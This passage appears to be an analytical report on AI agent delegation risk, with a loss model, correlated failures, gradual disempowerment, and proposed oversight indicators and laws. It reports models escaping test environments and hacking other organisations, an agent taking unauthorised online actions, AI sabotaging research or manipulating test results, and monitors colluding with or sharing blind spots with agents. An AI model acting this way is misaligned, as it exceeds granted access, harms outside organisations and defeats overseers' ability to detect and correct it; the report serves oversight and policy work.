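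| Steinhardt's forecasters: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Too low | Capability |
| Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened | Too low | Capability |

Forecasts of delegation depend on how capable agents become and on whether companies let them act without approval. An analyst in 2024 who predicted that agents would make 15% of work decisions could easily have been too pessimistic about their capability and too optimistic about companies' willingness to let them act alone. Those errors might cancel out, and the forecast could then come true for reasons the analyst never considered.

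The two also affect each other. Companies may hold back from using agents because agents make mistakes, so a better model can increase adoption. Better software didn't help robo-advisers much, because their customers' doubts were not about whether it could rebalance a portfolio. How much a better model increases the use of agents probably varies by task. A programmer may hand over more work as soon as a new model passes more tests, while a hospital might need years to change its rules on who can sign a discharge order.

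This sample is too small and selective to show how often automation forecasts fail. People still cite the $40 billion voice shopping forecast because it was so far off, but few mention Cerulli's robo-adviser forecast, which was nearly right. Someone who looked only at the robo-adviser forecasts from A.T. Kearney and BI Intelligence would conclude that analysts exaggerate by a factor of five or more. Including the forecasts that Cerulli and MyPrivateBanking made at around the same time would lead to a very different conclusion.

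A better record would start with a complete list of forecasts published before the outcomes were known. Gartner's ten predictions from October 2015 are one such list. Besides the two about agents and robo-bosses, they include forecasts that machines would write 20% of business content by 2018, that digital vandals would attack 20% of smart buildings by the end of 2018, and that smart agents would facilitate 40% of mobile interactions by 2020. No public count seems to exist for most of the ten, so a scorer would mark more of them "unknown" than "wrong".

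## How much delegation says about danger

Even an accurate count of the money and decisions handed to AI agents wouldn't show how much harm those agents could do. The argument that growing delegation is dangerous has four premises:

- Agents hold authority that they can use without asking anyone.
- Some of them may be misaligned.
- People may not notice when an agent misuses its authority.
- Some of the damage can't be undone.

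Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step of such an argument doesn't automatically support the rest. The evidence that agents hold usable authority is the strongest, because companies have already given them payment cards and access to live databases. The argument also requires at least one of those agents to be misaligned, which is much harder to establish. Standard tests can miss misalignment, so nobody can reliably estimate the share of agents that are misaligned.

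Misuse could go unnoticed because other AI systems do most of the monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues point out that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or collude with them. OpenAI says it monitors its models in most deployment settings, which leaves some unmonitored, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable monitoring.

Some damage is immediate and irreversible, such as the loss from a cryptocurrency transfer, an example Stein gives. Inside an AI company, damage could also grow with each new generation of models if misaligned agents shaped their successors' training. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", and it is the most speculative part of the argument.

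If all four premises hold, more delegation increases the possible harm, though not necessarily the chance that it happens. A firm that doubles its agents' spending limits doubles what a misaligned agent could spend, but doesn't make its agents more likely to be misaligned.

### A simple model of possible loss

This illustrative model estimates how much money a company could lose in one failure:

possible loss = n × v × h × u

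Here n is the number of agents that fail together, v is the value each can commit per hour without approval, h is the number of hours until someone stops them, and u is the share of the money that nobody can recover.

Imagine that a company has 200 purchasing agents, all running on the same model, and each can spend $2,000 an hour without approval. They all start sending payments to the wrong place. The company takes 2.5 hours to stop them and never recovers 60% of the money:

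200 × $2,000 × 2.5 × 0.6 = $600,000

The 2.5 hours comes from an incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, and the other numbers in the example are invented. In the incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. Counting the first 18 minutes would raise the loss to $672,000.

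| Change | Calculation | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × $2,000 × 2.5 × 0.6 | $600,000 |
| Limit of $500 an hour | 200 × $500 × 2.5 × 0.6 | $150,000 |
| Company stops the agents after 18 minutes | 200 × $2,000 × 0.3 × 0.6 | $72,000 |
| Four different models with 50 agents each, and only one model fails | 50 × $2,000 × 2.5 × 0.6 | $150,000 |

Using several models reduces the largest loss but not the average loss. If each model has an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, a company with one model should expect to lose $6,000 a year (1% of $600,000). A company with four should expect the same, because it has four separate 1% chances of losing $150,000, but it is almost four times as likely to have at least one failure. Tighter limits and faster detection reduce both the largest loss and the average. But tighter limits also mean more requests for approval, and a manager who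 gets hundreds a day may stop reading them.

The terms can also affect each other. When many agents fail at once, they produce many alerts, which may slow down reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that sets off 5,000 alerts. Clearing them would take about 100 weeks at the rate Anthropic has reported, which is about 50 reviews a week. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but doubling the number of agents could still slow reviews enough to more than double the loss.

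The model doesn't include the share of decisions that agents make. A retailer's 200 agents might make 90% of its purchasing decisions but each be able to move only $20 an hour. An investment company's two agents might make 1% of its decisions but each be able to move $200,000 an hour. With the same delay and recovery rate, the retailer could lose $6,000 and the investment company $600,000.

Possible loss can rise with delegation, because a company that delegates more decisions may also raise its agents' limits and employ fewer people who would notice a strange payment. But if the same agents took over more small orders within the same hourly limits, their share of decisions could rise from 50% to 90% without changing the possible loss.

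### Agents that go beyond their permissions

The model assumes that agents stay within their limits, but in several incidents in 2026 they did not. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked another company. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

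Nobody had intended those models to have internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes their access to a third party's misconfigured test environment. It also describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

A list of permissions would have been misleading in both cases. In Anthropic's tests, it would have left out internet access that the models had. In the institute's test, it would have included internet access but not shown that the model would use it in ways nobody had authorised.

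These incidents don't show how often an ordinary office agent would do the same, because the models in both Anthropic's and the institute's tests were deliberately running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. The rate of three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, would mean little for an agent that orders office supplies. They do show what capable models can reach. OpenAI said in August that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems.

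In the loss model, v should therefore be the amount an agent could commit with any access it can get, which may be far more than its official limit. If one of the 200 purchasing agents got hold of a finance director's login and could approve $500,000 an hour, it alone could cause a loss of $750,000, more than all 200 agents together could cause within their limits.

### Agents that fail together

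Many agents run on the same few models, so their failures may not be independent. Stein warns that an alignment failure in a widely used model would affect every agent built on it, and that one bad update could cause failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. No one seems to have measured how often agents become misaligned together, but researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, which gives some idea of how much the models have in common.

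*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested agents that bet on the answers to questions. Across four families of models, agents running on the same model had an error correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent agents:

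effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and 200 are equivalent to about 1.5. A company that has several copies of one model vote on each payment therefore gets little more protection than from a single copy.

Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had developed them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations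 of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models that get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither influences the other. A surprising election result would make most forecasters, including humans, wrong in the same direction. The correlations therefore probably overstate how many flaws the models share.

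Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer picked a model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some of that overlap is reasonable, because an applicant without the right skills should do badly everywhere. But the simulation shows how employers who chose their software separately could still reject many of the same people.

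Shared errors can also make problems harder to detect. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. A monitor built on the same model as the agents could similarly overlook misuse. A shared flaw could then cause more agents to fail and make it take longer for someone to stop them.

Splitting the 200 purchasing agents among four models therefore doesn't guarantee that only 50 will fail. The loss could range from $150,000 to $600,000, depending on how many of the models share the flaw.

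### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger, in which people as a whole could lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if every agent did what its owner asked. This wouldn't require a sudden failure or a misaligned agent.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work. Companies need workers, who spend their wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of this work, people lose the influence that came from being needed. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

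Competition could push companies and governments in this direction even if nobody wants the outcome. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against restrictions. Solutions can also create new problems. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy things but would depend on the government for the money.

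Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people may be richer than today but have little influence over the economy. In the absolute version, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outcompete them for resources.

The share of decisions that agents make matters much more here than in the loss model. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. Existing figures are poor substitutes for these measures. Gartner's 15% forecast is about day-to-day decisions, so it could come true while people still made every major decision. Advertisers already let Meta's software spend about $60 billion a year, but they set the budgets and can stop paying.

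Even a good measure of autonomous decisions could miss the early stages of people losing influence to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous agents. If a lawyer with an AI assistant takes over the work of five other lawyers, those five lose influence even though a person still signs every document.

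Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and at what point the loss of human influence becomes critical. Without answers to these questions, a rising share of decisions made by AI is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show how near people are to losing control.

### Objections to treating delegation as a danger sign

Delegation can increase because oversight has improved, and in such cases more delegation could come with less danger. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often, and a company that has tested an agent for a year may have good reason to raise the agent's spending limit.

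Reviewers' corrections can make an agent look more reliable than it is. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), a mathematical study tested mainly in simulations, calls this "masking". In one of its examples, an agent gets about 67% of its work right and reviewers fix 70% of the mistakes, so 90% of the final output is correct. A manager who sees only the 90% figure might decide that the agent no longer needs reviewers, and the success rate would then fall to 67%.

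Reviewers also have to keep up with the amount of work. In another of Azevedo's examples, an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the output they read. They have to read about 85% of the output to make 80% of it correct. If the agent's output doubled and the number of reviewers stayed the same, only about 67.5% would be correct. More delegation is therefore reassuring only if the company knows how often its agents are right before anyone corrects them.

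Another objection is that a few powerful agents matter more than a high average level of delegation. This is true of the investment company above, whose two agents could lose 100 times as much as the retailer's 200. But widespread agents with modest limits can also be dangerous if they fail together. If a million households had agents that could each spend $50 an hour, and all of them ran on the same faulty model, they could lose $125 million in 2.5 hours. It makes sense to track both the most powerful agents and how many agents depend on each model.

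People can also take authority back, as OpenAI did when it shut down its training service in July. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He expects conflict and collective action to change how people use AI, so trends could split or reverse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

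Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They doubt resistance would be enough and expect restrictions on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because restrictions sacrifice some of AI's benefits, which gives companies and countries a reason to evade them. Jedlička is right that people have often resisted new technologies, but he uses history to show what could happen, not how likely it is. The disagreement is mainly about whether people would still have any leverage by the time they objected, such as the leverage strikers have only while their employer needs them.

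Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone doesn't disempower people, since they may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. People can lose these even if nobody changes the rules. A manufacturer that has let agents do its purchasing for five years might still have the right to switch them off, but no longer employ anyone who knows its suppliers or how to order parts.

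## Proposed warning indicators and how they would work

A warning indicator is a measure that people track so that they can act before harm occurs. It needs four things:

- a fixed definition, so that the number changes only when the thing it measures changes
- a data holder who is willing or legally obliged to report it
- movement before the harm, early enough for someone to respond
- a threshold tied to an action

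Suppose a company has 200 AI purchasing agents and tracks the total they could spend per hour without approval. Its payment system stores every agent's limit, so the finance department can calculate the total daily. If each agent can spend $2,000 an hour, the total is $400,000. Once it passes $500,000, nobody may add an agent or raise a limit until the finance director has reviewed the existing agents and limits. The total rises as soon as someone raises a limit, before any agent has spent the money.

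Most published figures on delegation lack at least one of these. Gartner's figure for the share of work decisions delegated to AI agents has no fixed definition, and x402 payments leave a public record but have no threshold. The most detailed proposals come from researchers who study AI companies and from the UK AI Security Institute. These proposals give much more detail on what to measure than on what number should prompt action.

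### Measuring automation inside AI companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that develop AI. It recommends reading several together, because most can change for reasons unrelated to automation.

The simplest is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

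If agents take over researchers' work, a company should spend relatively more on processors and less on salaries. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 80%. If agents let it halve the $2 billion, the share rises to 88.9% (8 / 9). But the share also rises to 88.9% (16 / 18) if the company keeps all its researchers and spends another $8 billion on a training run. Cheaper processors could push the share down even while agents take on more work.

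A breakdown of computing power by use would help tell these cases apart. A company is probably automating more if the share of its processors used by internal coding and research agents grows relative to the share used to serve customers. A single large training run wouldn't produce that pattern. Companies already track spending and processor use for their budgets, so the main extra work is sorting processor use into categories.

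Data on how researchers spend their time is harder to collect. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies a researcher's activity from what is on their screen, for example as writing code, designing experiments, instructing agents or reviewing their output. The company would report the median and mean share of time spent on each activity. A shift from writing code to instructing agents would be good evidence of automation in practice.

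The share of time researchers spend on review can hide a decline in how closely they check code. If they keep spending 20% of their time on review while agents produce eight times as much code, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Hours of review per thousand lines would show the decline. The software would also miss time a researcher spends solving a problem while walking home, and employees may reasonably object to having their screens watched.

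In a subversion incident, an AI system tries to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating a test result. For each incident, the company would record what the system tried to do, how staff found out, how severe it was, and whether it looked deliberate or more like a misunderstood instruction. The indicator is the number and severity of incidents.

A count of incidents can rise because detection has improved. Suppose agents make 20 attempts in one quarter and the company detects 25% of them, then make 12 in the next quarter and it detects 75%. The count rises from five to nine even though attempts fell. If the company tested its detection rate separately each quarter, it could divide each count by that quarter's rate to recover the 20 and 12. The corrected figures would probably still be too low, since a capable system that is trying to hide something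 may be harder to catch than a test case.

Permission lists come closest to measuring formal authority. For each important action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or releasing a model, the company states whether an agent may do it alone, with later review or only with prior approval. These lists can give early warning because a company usually grants a permission before an agent uses it. An obvious trigger is the first time a company allows agents to start a training run above a certain cost without prior approval.

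Chan and colleagues note that a written permission may not match practice, since managers can grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought. So they also propose a short survey each time the company makes a high-stakes decision. Staff would report whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. The survey would measure an agent's real authority more accurately than written permissions do, although the trial with the farm data suggests that people underrate an agent's influence when asked afterwards.

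### Apollo Research's tests of human review

Pistillo and colleagues concentrate on review and decision-making because they think agents already do most of the routine work. They want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force that would turn their measures into a reporting standard.

One measure is the share of planted flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Testers hide these flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, among the agents' ordinary work.

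The miss rate depends heavily on how a miss is defined. Suppose testers plant 100 flaws. The monitors flag 90, and people spot four of the other ten during ordinary code review. Six escape both, so the miss rate is 6%. But a flag helps only if somebody acts on it. If people never open half of the 90 flags, 51 of the 100 flaws get no human response (6 + 45). A company should publish both numbers, particularly when its staff read only a tiny fraction of what the monitors flag.

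The test also needs many planted flaws. If reviewers catch all 30 planted flaws, their true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Catching all of 300 would lower that limit to about 1%.

This kind of test has precedents outside AI. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray feeds that airport screeners watch. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results the testers know but the laboratory doesn't. Reviewers tend to behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect planted flaws to overstate how well people catch real ones.

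Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on the automated monitors in Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming agents. Nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Apollo is right to point out this gap, though it would probably get more business if such tests became compulsory.

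### A backlog of 100 weeks

Another proposed indicator is the time people take to review and fix a problem, measured in three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. The OpenAI incident continued for 2.5 hours after a person began looking at it, so a measure that stopped at the start of the review would have recorded 18 minutes and left out about 89% of the delay.

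Pistillo and colleagues use a surge of flags to show how the indicator could warn a government that reviewers can't keep up. The calculation is:

backlog in weeks = flags waiting for review / reviews per week

A company with 5,000 flags to review and capacity for 50 reviews a week would need 100 weeks to clear them. If staff review the flags in order, the median flag waits about 50 weeks. With ten times as many reviewers, clearing the backlog would still take ten weeks, and clearing it in one week would take 100 times as many. Anthropic has said its reviews almost always happen within a week of the activity, so even a two-week backlog would be a clear change.

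The number of flags awaiting review is a better warning indicator than the average time to review, which can be misleading during a surge because it usually covers only completed reviews. If 5,000 flags arrived at once and staff reviewed 50 in the first week, the average would look normal because none of those 50 took more than a week, even though 4,950 flags were still waiting. The backlog would show the problem on the day the flags arrived.

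The company also has to decide which flags to count in the backlog. At Anthropic, AI filters pass only about 50 of each week's 100,000 flags on to people. If every raw flag counted, the backlog would grow by about 2,000 weeks of review work every week, even when nothing unusual was happening. If only flags that pass the filters counted, 5,000 extra flags might add only two or three to the backlog, because the filters usually pass one in 2,000. The 100-week backlog therefore assumes that the filters classify the incident as serious and send all 5,000 flags to people.

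A company could report four numbers each week: flags raised, flags closed by AI systems, flags sent to people and flags reviewed by people. Pistillo and colleagues want a separate count of the flags that agents resolve without human review, since a company with slow reviewers may be tempted to let agents close more flags.

The company could inform the regulator when the backlog reaches two weeks and pause the agents involved when it reaches four. At 50 reviews a week, those thresholds correspond to 100 and 200 waiting flags. These numbers are only illustrative. Pistillo and colleagues call a lengthening delay an "alarm bell" for government intervention, but don't propose a threshold.

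### Computing power and decisions that agents control

For the resources agents control, Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the computing power that agents may use for experiments without human approval. The company would add up the processor-hours that agents can commit this way. It should calculate totals for groups of agents that can coordinate as well as for each agent, because 1,000 agents with a limit of 100 processor-hours each could pool their limits to run an experiment of 100,000 processor-hours.

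Processors also get faster, so the same number of hours allows more computation each year. Reporting the number of calculations, or the share of the company's total capacity, would avoid that problem. A quota still covers only what the company meant to grant, a weakness it shares with v in the loss model.

Three further measures concern decisions that a company reserves for people:

- **The list itself.** The company names the decisions that agents may never authorise, such as large training runs, internal deployments and reductions in oversight. Much depends on the wording. If "large" means over $10 million, agents could approve ten runs at $9 million each.
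- **Flawed proposals that people reject.** Testers slip deliberately bad proposals into the approval process, and the company reports the share that managers turn down. A low share suggests rubber-stamping. But a company makes few decisions of this size, so it can't plant many fakes without managers becoming suspicious. With only five, each one moves the score by 20 percentage points.
- **Breaches.** The company describes every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. The natural threshold is one. The count depends on somebody noticing, and a company could also reduce it by shortening the list.

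If the list gets shorter while breaches fall, the company may just be allowing agents to do what it used to forbid. The three measures are therefore much more useful together.

### Indicators for payments and markets

Stein proposes that monitoring of AI agents in finance could track agents' share of all transactions, their concentration, the correlation between them, and early signs that they are causing stress in payment systems or markets.

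Agents' share of transactions is the number of transactions they make divided by the total number, and regulators would probably want it by value as well. Banks and card networks hold the records, but it is hard to tell which payments came from agents because payment tokens identify only some of them.

Concentration is the same calculation applied to one part of the market or one period. Agents could make 1% of a country's bank transfers and still make 60% of the transfers out of one small online bank on a Sunday night. The national figure would not show this. But a regulator that checks thousands of small segments every hour will also find some unusual ones by chance.

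Correlation measures whether agents act alike. Stein gives no formula, but a simple version compares how much the hourly number of withdrawals varies with how much it would vary if every agent acted independently:

ratio = variance of withdrawals per hour / (n × p × (1 − p))

Here n is the number of agents and p is the chance that any one of them withdraws money in a given hour. With 1,000 agents and a 1% chance, there would be ten withdrawals an hour on average, and the denominator would be 9.9. If the agents acted independently, the ratio would be near 1 and they would hardly ever make more than 20 withdrawals in an hour. If the hourly number had a standard deviation of 30, the variance would be 900 and the ratio about 91, which would mean that something was making the agents act together.

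A jump in the agents' ratio might have a harmless cause, such as many people setting agents to pay bills on the first of the month. Bad news about a bank would also make human customers withdraw money, so regulators could calculate the same ratio for them and look for times when only the agents' ratio jumps. The ratio would jump only as an agent bank run began, so a regulator that received the data monthly would learn about the run far too late.

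Stein leaves the thresholds to future work, including how concentrated agent transfers would have to be before one failure could set off others. Without thresholds, a regulator that learned that agents make 4% of payments wouldn't know whether to act.

Financial authorities currently monitor AI adoption and suppliers more than transactions. The Bank of England's survey, for example, measures adoption. Stein notes that some regulators also track how heavily critical institutions depend on a few language models. An October 2025 report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, describes how authorities could monitor AI adoption and reliance on a few suppliers. Measuring dependence on one supplier can give authorities warning of correlated failures, but it doesn't show how much money the agents built on that supplier's models can move.

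### Which laws would produce the data

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Chan and colleagues note that the framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send assessments of that risk to the state, according to the California Legislature's summary.

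These duties could reveal something about permissions and subversion, but they don't require a company to report any of the indicators above in a fixed form. The bar for reporting incidents is also high, and a count that starts only after someone is hurt can't give much warning. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a duty centred on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that materialise, and says that advocates of tighter rules want it to cover more incidents like this year's hackings by AI agents.

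In November 2026 a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended going further. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel's proposals would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Pistillo and colleagues add that the state's report recommends mandatory reporting similar to Anthropic's automation levels.

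The computing figure would resemble one of Chan and colleagues' metrics, but it would measure how much computing power agents use rather than how much they control.

| Rule | Status | Relevant information |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Law | Safety frameworks, incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use |
| California, November 2026 recommendations | Would need legislation | Computing power used to automate AI development, faster incident reports, audit findings |
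| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety and security protocols |
| EU, Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models | Companies choose whether to sign | Safety and security reports on models, shared with the EU's AI Office |
| US, FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Safety frameworks, with a role for independent verifiers |

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed rules mostly do not require specific information about what companies delegate to agents. They suggest clarifying that the required reports must include this information, which would probably be quicker than creating a new reporting system.

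Several of the proposals include the kind of action that an indicator should trigger. The FRONTIER Act would give the US Secretary of Commerce emergency powers, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security. California's panel wants state officials to be able to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The panel also wants the state to be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A long review backlog or a breach of a reserved decision could be part of the evidence for halting a model, but the panel's test is a legal judgement with no numerical threshold.

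All the rules in the table apply only to AI developers, so a retailer that gives company cards to 200 AI purchasing agents would have nothing to report.

### How indicators fail

Some indicators stop being informative as they approach their maximum. Claude already writes over 90% of Anthropic's merged code, so that figure can rise by less than ten points, however much more authority the company gives its agents. Chan and colleagues describe a related problem in which the last step to be automated matters most. In a research process with 20 one-day steps, agents might learn to do 19 almost instantly while a person still takes a day to choose the direction. The process is then 95% automated and takes a day. If agents take over the remaining step, the indicator rises by only five points, but the process takes minutes and involves no person.

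Other indicators fail because people start trying to improve the number. If a company promises to review every flag within 24 hours, reviewers can meet the target by skimming. Adding a second indicator that worsens when people game the first makes this harder. For example, reviewers who skim will finish faster but catch fewer planted flaws.

Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation in their self-reports because they fear government intervention. A company that wants to impress customers or investors has an incentive to overstate it. Even an honest company may define a task or an incident differently from its competitors, so a regulator could mistake a difference in definitions for a difference in risk.

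Many of the measures miss private deployments. Public tool registries don't cover them, and AI companies receive no usage logs when a bank runs an openly available model on its own servers.

Timing is probably the most serious weakness. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, which record automation that has already happened. Capital share, time use and incident counts are all lagging indicators. Permission lists and discretionary computing power can change earlier, because they measure what agents are allowed to do before they do it.

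Some AI companies already have thresholds for the pace of AI progress. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy sets one at two years of progress, measured at the 2018 to 2024 rate, within a single year. This kind of threshold can't replace one for delegation, because a company could pass it while people still made the important decisions, or hand those decisions to AI while progress stayed slow.

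### Voluntary disclosure, confidential reports and audits

Voluntary disclosure is quick and needs no legislation. A company can add a measure as soon as it becomes useful, but it can drop one just as easily. Chan and colleagues report that in 2024 many leading AI companies stopped disclosing the computing power used for their models' initial training. They also expect companies to leave out weak test results or report them selectively.

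Confidential reporting suits information that competitors or attackers could use, such as detailed permission lists. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for it, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. They consider four measures promising: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and the capital share.

A published total can hide the fact that most incidents come from one company, though. If four companies report two incidents each and a fifth reports 22, readers see only the total of 30. The regulator could see each company's count, but the public would have to trust it to act. Senate Bill 53 already exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risk from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use that law to check whether the state responded to a warning.

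Neither approach shows that the numbers are right. An independent auditor can inspect raw records, plant flaws without telling the reviewers, and check that two companies use the same definitions. This is the strongest option for accuracy, if the auditor gets access. The public may still see little of the evidence, as with METR's redacted report on Anthropic. California's panel wants auditors to give state regulators unredacted findings, which would let the state see trade secrets without revealing them to competitors.

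Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they check. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The panel suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Newsom has already signed laws that set up a framework for independent verifiers and a public register of AI auditors.

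Compulsory audits have been politically difficult. An earlier version of Senate Bill 53 required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Auditors with deep access could also leak valuable information, and there may not be enough qualified auditors for every large developer.

A review backlog can grow from nothing to 100 weeks in a day, so an annual audit would be too slow to catch it. The company would have to send the regulator backlog figures automatically, and the auditor would check that the system counts every flag. Companies could publish the full list of reserved decisions, because it changes slowly and reveals little confidential information.
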